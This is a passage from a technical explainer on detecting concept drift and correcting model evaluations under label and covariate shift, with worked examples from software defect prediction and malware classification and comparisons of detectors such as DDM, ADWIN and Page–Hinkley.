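When one class is rare, a model can become nearly useless on it without much effect on the overall error rate. At a base rate of 5%, the model that flags 80% of defective code changes and 10% of clean ones has an error rate of 10.5%, and missed defects account for only one percentage point of that. If its recall halves to 40%, the error rate rises to 12.5%. This is still below DDM's alarm level after 1,000 cases, which is 13.4%, so DDM would probably never raise an alarm. If the model stopped flagging anything, its error rate would fall to 5%, which DDM would register as an improvement.

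The remedy is to follow each class separately. Among the first 1,000 changes, about 50 are defective, and the model misses 20% of them. If DDM follows only this miss rate, its alarm level is 0.37. When the miss rate rises to 60%, the alarm comes after about 20 more defective changes, or about 400 more changes in total. DDM-OCI, a version of DDM for rare classes, follows recall in a similar way but gives recent cases more weight. Linear Four Rates follows recall and precision for both classes. Its alarms need some interpretation, because precision also falls when defects merely become rarer.

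Tracking recall and the false positive rate avoids that problem, but the detector can estimate recall only from confirmed defects, which are few and often the last cases to be labelled.

### Detection from inputs and predictions

A detector without labels can compare recent inputs with older ones using a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time by finding the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) covers all features together by checking whether cases from the same period resemble each other more than they resemble cases from the other period. A third option is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does better than guessing, the inputs have changed.

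Such tests react to any sufficiently large change in the inputs, whether or not it affects the model. For example, an influx of documentation commits would trigger an alarm even if the model handled them as well as any others. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) says these methods raise many false alarms because they leave out the classifier.

One way to take the model into account is to test its outputs. A change in a feature the model ignores cannot affect its scores, but a change in the base rate usually will. If the base rate fell from 20% to 5% under pure label shift, the example model would flag 13.5% of changes instead of 24%. An evaluator can sometimes estimate the new base rate from this share. *STUDD* (2021) trains a second model, the student, to imitate the first. If the imitation gets worse on new data, the inputs have probably drifted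 from the student's training data.

A model's confidence can also be used to estimate its accuracy. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 800 of 1,000 changes a defect probability of 0.05 and the other 200 a probability of 0.6, and flags only those 200. It should be correct on 95% of the first group and 60% of the second, so its expected accuracy is 88%. If next month's changes split 600 to 400, the estimate falls to 81%, and the team can calculate this before any labels arrive. The estimate is correct under covariate shift if the probabilities were right for each kind of change, not just on average.

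### A change that leaves no trace in the inputs

All these methods fail if the relation between inputs and labels changes and the inputs don't. In this invented project, developers make 500 large and 500 small changes every year:

| | Changes per year | Defective in year 1 | Defective in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 500 | 200 (40%) | 50 (10%) |
| Small | 500 | 50 (10%) | 200 (40%) |

A model learns in the first year to flag large changes. In the second year, its recall falls from 80% to 20% and its accuracy from 65% to 35%, but the distribution of inputs and the base rate stay the same. Because the model's scores depend only on the inputs, their distribution doesn't change either, and a confidence-based estimate of accuracy would remain at 65%.

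The argument holds for any test that uses only the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that any statistic calculated from the inputs alone keeps the same distribution as long as the inputs do. A test that gives a false alarm in 5% of unchanged years will also give an alarm in 5% of years like the second one, which is no better than chance. More unlabelled data would not help, but a small random sample of labels would help. With 50 labelled changes from the second year, the margin of error on the accuracy is about 14 points either way, which is enough to tell 35% from 65%.

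Cerqueira and colleagues benchmarked ABCD(X), an input-only detector that compresses the inputs and tracks how well it can reconstruct them. It detected the change with an F1 of 0.98 when they shuffled the order of the features, but its F1 was zero when they relabelled all cases of one class as another and left the inputs unchanged.

It also scored zero when they removed many cases of one class, and 0.02 when they removed all cases in which a chosen feature was above its median. The limit on input-only tests does not explain these failures, because removing cases by feature value changes the inputs, and removing cases of one class usually does too. Perhaps the remaining cases were still easy to reconstruct. An input-only detector can miss drift even when the inputs have changed, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that even the inputs are stable.

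### Alarms that do not call for retraining

Error-based detectors can mislead in the opposite way. Under covariate shift, a model's overall error rate can rise because the kinds of change it predicts least accurately become more common. The detector would correctly flag the increase, but retraining would help little if the model already predicts each kind as well as the features allow.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured the effect of this mistake on artificial data streams. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. When the relation between inputs and labels had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 0.867 to 0.917 on SEA streams and from 0.604 to 0.862 on STAGGER streams.

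Oda's own detector is meant to distinguish the two situations using two quantities calculated from an old and a recent window of data. The first is how much information the inputs give about which window a case came from. The second is how much information the label adds once the inputs are known, and it is zero if P(y|x) is unchanged. In the project with large and small changes, the first quantity would be zero and the second 0.063, out of a maximum of 0.693. But the second quantity also rises under label shift, so an alarm based on it does not prove concept drift in the strict sense, and correcting for the base rate might be enough.

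### How well do detectors work?

Oda compared detectors at their usual settings on streams of 20,000 cases. Some streams did not change, and the others changed halfway through:

| Detector | False alarms | Missed drifts | Delay in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 0.65 | 0.05 | 21–660 |
| ADWIN | 0.18 | 0.60 on SEA | 56–5,320 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.13 | 0.05 | 90–690 |
| Classifier on inputs only | 0.00 | 1.00 when only P(y\|x) changed | 1,000 |
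| Oda's detector | 0.00 | 0.00 | 500–1,650 |

Page–Hinkley adds up how far the errors exceed their running average and raises an alarm when the sum has risen far enough above its lowest value. ADWIN's misses on SEA are consistent with its bound, because that change lowered an unadapted model's accuracy by only about five points. DDM gave false alarms in 80% of runs on streams that never changed. Oda's detector made no mistakes in these runs, but it was slower than DDM, and its designer chose the streams.

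Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, reached a different verdict on DDM. In their main comparison of ten detectors on 16 data sets, DDM and Page–Hinkley were slow but gave few false alarms, while ADWIN found the most drifts and gave more false ones. A smaller experiment of theirs may explain the disagreement. They ran the same detectors on one artificial stream with gradual drift and varied only the model whose errors the detectors followed:

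| Model | Detector | Average cases between false alarms | Missed drifts | Average delay in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 70% | 2,689 |
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 40% | 518 |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 40% | 711 |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 20% | 603 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | DDM | 23,130 | 80% | 358 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 30% | 405 |

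DDM raised false alarms about 170 times as often with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from one case at a time, as with naive Bayes. A detector's false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on the model it monitors, so a team cannot simply take the rate from a published benchmark.

Results on real data are less encouraging. Cerqueira and colleagues took seven real data sets, shuffled each to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point. They tuned each detector's settings on the other six data sets. For sudden changes in which one class took another's label, the best detector, SEED, had an F1 of only 0.37. For sudden changes in the base rate, the best was ADWIN, with 0.31. Some detectors found nearly every drift by raising alarms almost constantly. GMA's recall was at least 0.97 for every type of drift, but at least 92% of its alarms were false. Under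 gradual drift, DDM's recall was between 0.69 and 0.89, and at least 92% of its alarms were also false.

These results may still be too favourable, because every label arrived immediately and the shuffling removed any dependence between neighbouring cases. When errors cluster, a chance run of them is easier to mistake for drift.

### Changes in a defect model's explanations

In *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects*, Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam (2023) looked for drift in 20 software projects without using the labels of new commits. For each commit, an explanation method calculated how much each feature, such as the number of added lines, contributed to the model's prediction. They split the commits into chronological groups of 100 and, for each group, counted how many earlier groups had significantly different explanations. A lasting rise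 in this count signalled drift.

The true dates of drift in these projects are unknown, so the researchers compared their alarms with those that Page–Hinkley gave on labelled data, using the model's error rate, recall and other scores. The different versions of their method did not differ significantly. The reference alarms are also doubtful. For WordPress, they fell at groups such as 24, 53, 82, 111 and 142, nearly always 29 to 32 groups apart, and the researchers note that evenly spaced alarms are likely to be false. Many implementations of Page–Hinkley wait for 30 observations after each restart, so the detector may have given an alarm almost as soon as it could.

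Explanations, like other label-free signals, miss drift that changes the labels but not the inputs. For a fixed model they depend only on the inputs, so they would have stayed the same in the project where large and small changes swapped risk levels. Their advantage is that they can show a developer which features caused an alarm.

In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) use labels to avoid the blind spot. They train a new decision tree on each period and compare the rules of successive trees. With two-month periods and one measure of change, larger rule changes tended to go with larger losses of accuracy in the next period for every pair of malware families. No method was best for all pairs.

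### Retraining when an alarm sounds

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested whether alarms can save retraining. They used 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families, and each model had to tell one family from another. They divided each family's apps into batches of 50 in order of date, then retrained the models never, after every batch, or only after an alarm. Their preferred detector, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around one batch and gives an alarm when the share of later apps outside it changes enough. These are the averages for a neural network:

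| Retraining | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| After every batch | 96.7% | None |
| After a one-class alarm | 94.9% | About 65% |
| After a clustering alarm | 94.8% | About 58% |
| After an MMD alarm | 93.8% | About 69% |

Following the alarms thus preserved most of the benefit with about a third of the retraining. But the researchers tuned the models on the test data and chose the detectors' thresholds after seeing which gave good results, so a team starting today should expect somewhat less benefit. They also did not try retraining after every third batch, which would have required about as much retraining as following the one-class alarms. Without that comparison, the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the timing of the retraining and how much from retraining at all.

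In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) compared resetting a model after drift alarms with resetting it on a fixed schedule, though without giving each method equal resources. They ranked 22 methods by accuracy on 11 data streams, with 1 as the best rank. For naive Bayes, the fixed schedule, usually a reset every 60 cases, had a median rank of 12, compared with 14 for DDM alarms and 16 for ADWIN alarms. For Hoeffding trees, the median ranks were 13 for the fixed schedule, 9 for DDM and 12 for ADWIN. A random forest regularly retrained on all past data, with no detector, had a median rank of 3.

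They conclude that higher accuracy after an alarm does not prove that the detector found drift. Frequent updates improve accuracy whenever neighbouring cases resemble each other, and a detector with many false alarms triggers frequent updates. In one of their streams, which contained forest cover data, a rule that repeated the previous label was right 91.4% of the time, more often than any of the models.

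### Choosing an alarm level

Every repeat of a drift test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and a team runs it daily, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. If the team tests 14 independent features separately, the chance is 51% on the first day.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. For 14 features over 30 days, a total risk of 5% allows each test about 0.012%. This makes small drifts hard to detect, and it requires a planned end, which most monitoring does not have. Oda instead uses a method based on betting. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the data have changed, at odds that give it no advantage if they have not. If the data have not changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts.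 However, this method takes longer to detect drift. Oda reports a delay 20% longer than with uncorrected repeated tests in one comparison and 1.8 to 2.6 times as long in another.

The alarm level should also depend on the number of cases. The population stability index (PSI), popular in credit scoring, divides a feature into bins and adds up the differences between the old and new shares in each. Many teams treat a value above 0.2 as drift, whatever the sample size. With ten equally filled bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9/n for n new cases, or 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days without drift. PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. MMD almost never gave a false alarm but missed nearly all the shifts that Singh introduced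 into one feature.

A team can set its own alarm threshold by simulation. It draws many artificial histories from the model's results in a period it believes was stable, then raises the threshold until false alarms are as rare as it needs, perhaps one a year. Next, it adds a drop in recall large enough to matter in practice and measures how long the detector takes to detect it. If neighbouring cases are related, the team should draw whole days or groups of commits, because drawing single cases would make false alarms look rarer than they are. Some detectors may fail this test. When Oda tried to eliminate false alarms on unchanged streams, no setting of DDM achieved it, and Page–Hinkley did so only at a threshold where it missed every SEA drift.

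The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often drift occurs. Suppose it occurs in one month out of 20, and a monthly test detects 80% of drifts and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Then only 46% of its alarms are real. If retraining takes little effort, the team can retrain after every alarm. If it requires 2,000 labels, the team could first label a random sample of perhaps 100 recent cases and check whether the model's performance has fallen.

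## Can an evaluation be corrected when only the base rate has changed?

An evaluation can be corrected without new labels if the change really is label shift. The old test gives the model's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), which stay the same under label shift, and new unlabelled data show how often the model now makes a positive prediction. The evaluator can use these three numbers to calculate the new base rate, then recalculate every score that depends on it. If something else has changed, this calculation gives a wrong answer, and unlabelled data do not always reveal the mistake.

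### From the flagged share to the base rate

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call the method black-box shift estimation, because it uses only a model's predictions and ignores how the model works. By the law of total probability, the share of new cases that receive prediction i is

s_i = Σ_j P(prediction i | true class j) · q_j

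where q_j is the unknown new share of class j. A prediction depends on the true class only through the features, so under label shift P(prediction i | true class j) is the same as in the old test. Collecting these probabilities in a matrix C, with one column for each true class, gives

C·q = s, and therefore q = C⁻¹·s

C is the confusion matrix of the old test with each column divided by its total. For the model that flags 80% of defective changes and 10% of clean ones, the two rows are

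not flagged: 0.90·(1 − π) + 0.20·π

flagged: 0.10·(1 − π) + 0.80·π

Suppose the model flags 17% of this month's changes. Setting the second row equal to 0.17 and solving for the base rate π gives

π = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

The base rate was 20% in the old test, so defects have become half as common. A team that only counted the flags would have estimated the rate at 17%.

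The idea is older than its current name. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used it in 1966. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, equates it with a 2008 method called "adjusted classify and count".

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, derive a margin of error for such estimates. If the old test had 2,000 labelled changes, 400 of them defective, and the new sample has 1,000 unlabelled ones, the 95% margin is about 4 percentage points, which gives a range of 6% to 14% for the base rate. Unlimited unlabelled data would reduce the margin only to about 2 points, because the old test measured the TPR and FPR imprecisely. On five data sets with artificial label shift, Vaz and colleagues' intervals contained the true rate at least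 95% of the time in all but one scenario, where the figure was 94%.

### Correcting scores, probabilities and thresholds

With the new base rate, the evaluator can reweight the old test cases. Each case gets the new share of its class divided by the old share, which is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 for defective changes and 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 for clean ones:

| | Old test | Weight | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
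| Defective, flagged | 320 | 0.5 | 160 |
| Defective, not flagged | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Clean, flagged | 160 | 1.125 | 180 |
| Clean, not flagged | 1,440 | 1.125 | 1,620 |

Precision falls from 320/480, or 0.67, to 160/340, or 0.47. Accuracy rises from 0.88 to 0.89. The precision formula would give the same result here, but the weights also work for scores without a simple formula, such as PR-AUC. If the base rate could be anywhere from 6% to 14%, precision could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.57.

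The model's probabilities need correcting too. If p is the old probability of a defect, and w₁ and w₀ are the weights for defective and clean changes, Bayes' rule gives

new probability = w₁·p / (w₁·p + w₀·(1 − p))

The correction changes a predicted probability of 0.60 to 0.40, and one of 0.30 to 0.16. An old score of 0.69, rather than 0.50, now corresponds to a true probability of 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.69 lowers the TPR and FPR, so the team has to measure both again on the old test cases before it recalculates precision.

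This adjustment leaves the model unchanged, whereas Lipton and colleagues retrain the model on weighted examples. They warn that correcting a classifier when no shift has occurred might damage it, because the estimated weights are noisy. They suggest correcting only when a test indicates that a shift is likely.

### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker had proposed another way to find the new base rate in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), using the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. The evaluator takes the old base rate as the first estimate, uses Bayes' rule to adjust the model's probability for every new case to that estimate, and then takes the average of the adjusted probabilities as the next estimate. The evaluator repeats the adjustment and averaging until the estimate stops changing. This is an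 instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when some of the data, here the labels, are missing.

Suppose the example model gives flagged changes a probability of 0.667 and all others 0.053, both correct at the old base rate of 20%. If 17% of new changes are flagged, EM's successive estimates of the new base rate are 15.7%, 13.5%, 12.2% and 11.4%, and they converge to 10%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that the likelihood EM maximises is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum.

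Both methods give 10% here because the example model outputs only two probabilities, which contain no more information than a flag. A real model gives a range of scores, and EM can use the difference between 0.55 and 0.95, which is lost when scores are reduced to flags. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of EM's advantage to this extra information. In its experiments on synthetic data and images, EM's squared error was up to ten times lower than that of black-box shift estimation.

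However, EM needs calibrated probabilities because it treats each one as the true risk at the old base rate. If the example model were overconfident and gave flagged changes a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.667, EM would estimate a base rate of 16% instead of 10%. Even if the base rate had stayed the same and the model still flagged 24% of changes, EM would estimate it at 26%. The confusion-matrix method would get both cases right because it uses only the flags, not the probabilities. In a simple symmetrical example, Garg and colleagues show that EM's error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift, so miscalibration matters most when the base rate has changed a lot.

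Alexandari and colleagues reduce the problem by starting EM from the model's average predicted probability on old held-out data instead of the share of positive labels. The EM estimate then at least stays the same when the base rate hasn't changed.

### Are defect predictors calibrated well enough?

Several are not, according to Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*. They tested three models on the Qt and OpenStack data and measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed defect rates. They then applied two standard remedies, fitted on held-out data:

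| Model and project | Original error | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJIT, OpenStack | 35% | 36% | 2% |
| DeepJIT, Qt | 33% | 34% | 2% |
| CodeBERT4JIT, OpenStack | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| CodeBERT4JIT, Qt | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| LApredict, OpenStack | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| LApredict, Qt | 3% | 2% | 3% |

DeepJIT's probabilities were mostly too high. On Qt, where 8% of commits are labelled defective, its average prediction must have been around 40%. EM that started from the labelled base rate would estimate a large rise in defects even if the data had not changed.

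Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by one number, which moves every probability towards 50% or away from it. Correcting DeepJIT's errors requires lowering every probability, which temperature scaling cannot do. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant. Alexandari and colleagues likewise found that EM worked best on images after calibration methods that include such a constant, one of which is identical to Platt scaling when there are two classes. A team that wants to use EM with a defect model should therefore apply Platt scaling first, and check on further held-out data that it worked, since it barely helped LApredict.

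### The same flagged share, three explanations

The correction relies on the TPR and FPR being the same as in the old test. If they have changed, a flagged share of 17% can mean something quite different:

| Base rate | TPR | FPR | Precision | Defective share of unflagged changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 2.4% |
| 3% | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 13.3% |

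In the second row, the model has started to raise more false alarms. The estimated base rate is more than three times the true one, and reviewers who expect almost half of the alarms to be real will find that only about one in seven is. In the third row, the base rate has not changed, but the model misses more than half of the defects. Someone relying on the correction would attribute the drop in flags to better code.

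Malware detection shows how large this error can become. The recall of Haque and colleagues' LightGBM classifier fell from 98.3% to 35.9% on apps from 2018 to 2025. If 37% of those apps were malware, as in the collection overall, the classifier would flag about 14% of them. Black-box shift estimation with the classifier's original error rates would then put the malware share at 12%. The evaluator would conclude that malware had become rarer, when in fact the classifier was missing nearly two thirds of it.

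*Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) points out that most reports of good performance with the confusion-matrix correction come from experiments in which researchers created the label shift themselves. Lipton and colleagues also created the shift in their image experiments. Such experiments show that the method works when its assumption holds, but not how often the assumption holds in real data. The assumption is less natural for defect prediction than for diagnosis.

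### Weak models, rare classes and new classes

Even under true label shift, the estimate can be too noisy to use. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, which is 0.70 for the example model, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by 1.4 points. If a model flags 40% of defective changes and 30% of clean ones, the same error changes it by 10 points. If it flags both classes equally often, the flagged share contains no information about the base rate, and the matrix C has no inverse.

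Some defect predictors come close to this at their usual threshold. In tests by Shahini and colleagues, LApredict had a recall of 2.4% on Qt, so an error of one percentage point in its flagged share would change the estimated base rate by more than 40 points. Lowering the threshold or using the scores directly would help. Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing among models by the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. This value measures how far the matrix is from having no inverse, and an evaluator can calculate it from old labels alone.

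Noise can also produce impossible results. If the example model flags 9% of new changes, less than its FPR, the estimated base rate is −1.4%. The usual remedy is to replace negative estimates with zero.

The base rate of a rare class is hard to estimate because a small error in the FPR can shift the estimate by more than the true rate. In the Linux data of Nguyen and colleagues, about 0.6% of the test commits introduced a vulnerability. With a model like the one in the example, a one-point error in the FPR would change the estimated base rate by 1.4 points, more than twice the true rate. When there are many classes, a model may never predict the rarest one, which makes the matrix singular. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predicted probabilities instead of the decisions, or merging the rare class with another and no longer estimating it separately.

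A class that did not exist in the old data is a more basic problem, because C has no column for it. The method divides its cases among the old classes, and nothing in the result shows this. A similar problem arises if the labelling rules differ. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examines a case in which the target's labelling standard could not represent one of the classes. The procedures it tested for estimating class shares and detecting the problem did not reveal this, so the correction had to come from the documentation of the patient groups. For a software team, the equivalent check is whether the project has changed what it records as a bug.

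### What can be checked without labels?

Under label shift, every classifier should lead to the same estimate of the base rate, apart from noise. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) therefore suggests treating a significant disagreement as a sign that the label-shift assumption is wrong. The cautious model from earlier flags 60% of defective changes and 2% of clean ones, so if the estimated base rate of 10% is right, it should flag 7.8% of all changes. If it flags 12% instead, it gives an estimate of 17%, and at least one of the two estimates must be wrong.

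Vaz and colleagues test for label shift using the whole distribution of scores. Under label shift, the new scores must be a mixture of the old scores of defective changes and the old scores of clean ones. The test finds the proportion that fits best, measures the remaining gap between the mixture and the new scores, and uses simulation to see whether chance could explain it. Lipton and colleagues propose a similar check on the features, which compares the reweighted old cases with the new ones.

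None of these checks can detect clean changes that start to look exactly like defective ones. Suppose this happens to 7% of clean changes, perhaps because coding agents write large, complicated changes that turn out to be harmless. The example model's FPR then rises to 0.15. If the true base rate is 3%, the new data are identical to a mixture with 10% defective changes. Every classifier will give an estimate of 10%, and the mixture will fit perfectly. No test on unlabelled data can distinguish this case from real label shift.

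A small labelled sample can distinguish between the explanations in the table. Suppose the team inspects 50 flagged and 50 unflagged changes, chosen at random within each group. If the base rate is 10% and the assumption holds, it should find about 24 defects among the flagged changes and one among the unflagged. Under the explanation in the second row, it should find about 7 and none, and under the third, about 26 and 7. The inspection has to be thorough, because a recent change with no reported bug may still be defective.

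The same 100 labels also give an estimate of the base rate that does not depend on the label shift assumption. The team multiplies the defective share of each group by the group's share of all changes and adds the results. The margin is roughly 4 points, about the same as for the estimate without labels. For a two-class model, the correction therefore saves fewer labels than one might expect, and it is mainly useful when nobody can label anything yet.

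If the assumption seems sound, the team can combine the label-free estimate with one from a random labelled sample. Vaz and colleagues average the two, giving more weight to the one with the smaller expected error. When the two are about equally accurate, the combined error is about 30% lower than that of either alone. If the team has larger labelled samples from both periods, it can use the formal tests in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022), which test for each kind of shift separately, including whether P(x|y) has changed.

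### Newer estimators

Recent work has mainly reduced the noise in the estimates. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, treats both the confusion matrix and the new class shares as uncertain, and pulls the estimates for similar classes, such as cars and buses, towards each other. The output is a range of plausible shares for each class instead of a single figure. Kimura compared the method with four others on image collections with artificial label shift. These are the results next to those of the strongest competitor, a maximum-likelihood method. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and true class shares:

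| Data | Error, competitor | Error, new method | Accuracy after correction, competitor | Accuracy after correction, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | 0.010 | 0.002 | 96.3% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 0.052 | 0.025 | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.71 | 0.22 | 73.4% | 78.3% |

Some of these results need confirmation. The competitor's class shares were already almost exact on MNIST, so better shares can hardly explain a gain of 2.3 percentage points in accuracy. Kimura also lists an error of 2.10 for EM on CIFAR-100, although two sets of shares can differ by at most 2. The method helps most when there are many related classes with few examples each, but a model that only separates defective from clean changes has no similar classes to draw on.

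Two papers extend the correction to base rates that keep changing. In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), a small unlabelled batch arrives in each round, and the goal is to do nearly as well as the best model for that round. Choosing how many batches to average involves the same trade-off as choosing a window of test data. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, track the changing class shares with methods from online regression and achieve the best possible rate without knowing the amount of drift in advance. Their methods often improved accuracy by 1–3%. Both papers assume that P(x|y) never changes.

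### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the weights depend on the features instead of the class. Each old test case gets the weight Q(x)/P(x), where P(x) is how common its features were in the old data and Q(x) is how common they are now. One way to estimate this ratio is to train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and convert its probabilities into odds.

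These weights can vary far more than those for label shift. In the label-shift example, the only weights were 0.5 and 1.125, and the 2,000 reweighted test cases are about as informative as 1,880 unweighted ones. If a kind of change made up 1% of the old test but makes up 30% of this month's changes, its 20 test cases each get a weight of 30, and the full test is only as informative as about 210 unweighted cases. Lipton and colleagues note that, in training, it may be better to accept the bias of an unweighted model than the variance of a weighted one.

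Moreo's experiments also suggest caution. He trained language models to classify reviews from one website and gradually mixed in reviews from another. On average, none of the four methods designed to keep probabilities calibrated under various kinds of shift did better than ordinary Platt scaling, which does not adjust for shift. EM also did poorly, as expected, since it assumes label shift.

The same data give different results under the two assumptions. Suppose again that the example model flags 17% of new changes instead of 24%. Under label shift, the base rate is 10% and precision has fallen from 0.67 to 0.47. If instead the share of risky-looking changes has fallen but each kind of change is as risky as before, the old probabilities are still correct. The base rate is their average, 15.7%, and precision is still 0.67. In this case, adjusting the probabilities by Bayes' rule would make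 them wrong. Labels for 50 flagged changes would usually be enough to tell a precision of 0.67 from one of 0.47.

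## How should a model be evaluated when the data keep changing?

The answer depends on what the score is for. A team choosing between two methods needs to know which does better across many periods. A team planning next quarter's code reviews needs a forecast for one model, with a realistic margin of error. If the model is already in use, the team needs to know how well it works now. The same dated records can serve all these purposes, but in different ways:

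| Decision | Procedure | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method | Walk-forward evaluation of all candidates on the same periods | The difference between methods in each period |
| Forecasting next quarter | Walk-forward evaluation of the whole training and updating routine | The spread of scores across periods |
| Monitoring a deployed model | Testing on each new case, with more weight on recent ones | Current recall and false positive rate |

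### One cut-off date or many

The simplest time-ordered test is a dated hold-out, in which the evaluator trains the model on data from before a cut-off date and tests it on data from after that date. However, a single cut-off date samples only one episode of drift. If the developers happened to rewrite half the project during the test period, the score reflects that rewrite. If little changed, the score doesn't show how much a rewrite would hurt the model's performance.

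Cerqueira and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons of forecasting procedures for giving cross-validation several test folds but the hold-out only one. One remedy is to repeat the hold-out at randomly chosen cut-off dates, with a fixed length of training data before each date and test data after it.

Walk-forward evaluation repeatedly moves the test period forward in time, and the evaluator has to decide whether to keep the oldest training data. With twelve quarters of history, the first run might train on quarters 1 to 4 and test on quarter 5. To test on quarter 6, an expanding window trains on quarters 1 to 5, while a sliding window drops the first quarter and trains on 2 to 5. Both give eight test quarters. The expanding window provides more training data, but more of it is out of date. The conflicting results for defect predictors suggest that neither is always better, so the window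 length is a setting to compare like any other.

### Matching the retraining schedule

A walk-forward score measures a model together with the routine for updating it. The tests of Drebin and the defect predictors showed that a frozen model's score can underestimate the performance a team would get by retraining. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a test with monthly retraining can make a model look reliable when nobody retrains it in practice.

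*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) gives an example from fraud detection. Over four successive test windows, the F1 of an unchanged model fell from 0.27 to 0.20 and its PR-AUC fell by 46%. Retrained models had an F1 6.4% to 9.5% higher (about 0.02), but they declined too. Fraud also fell from 3.49% to 3.13% of cases between the second and third windows, but that change alone would lower PR-AUC by about a tenth at most.

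*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) tests loan-default prediction on nine yearly windows from 2010 to 2018. One of its policies retrains the model every year on the previous three years of loans, so the 2015 model learns from loans issued between 2012 and 2014. Any change the evaluator makes after seeing a year's results takes effect only in the following year. A strict version would also withhold outcomes that nobody knew at the time of training, since a loan issued in late 2014 may default years later.

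### Test, then train

A model that keeps learning can be tested and trained on the same cases. It makes a prediction for each case, which counts towards its score, and learns from the case once the label arrives. This is called prequential (short for "predictive sequential") or test-then-train evaluation. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) calls it the most common strategy in practice for such models.

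Let e_k be 1 if the prediction for case k was wrong and 0 if it was right. The plain prequential error after i cases is their average:

P(i) = (1/i) × Σ e_k, summed from k = 1 to i

This average includes the mistakes the model made when it had hardly learned anything, so it tends to be too pessimistic about the current model. After drift, it also mixes new results with a long and possibly irrelevant past. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, recommend forgetting old results, either by averaging only the last w cases or by using a fading factor α slightly below 1:

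P_α(i) = Σ α^(i−k)·e_k / Σ α^(i−k), summed from k = 1 to i

The evaluator needs to store only two numbers, the numerator S and the denominator N. With each new case, S becomes e_i + α·S and N becomes 1 + α·N. For example, if α is 0.9 and a model gets two cases right and then two wrong, S is 1.9 and N is 3.439, so the fading error S/N is 0.55, compared with a plain average of 0.50.

The difference grows with the length of the history. Suppose a model's error rate is 20% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 40%. These are the expected estimates:

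| Cases since the jump | Plain average | Last 400 cases | Fading factor 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

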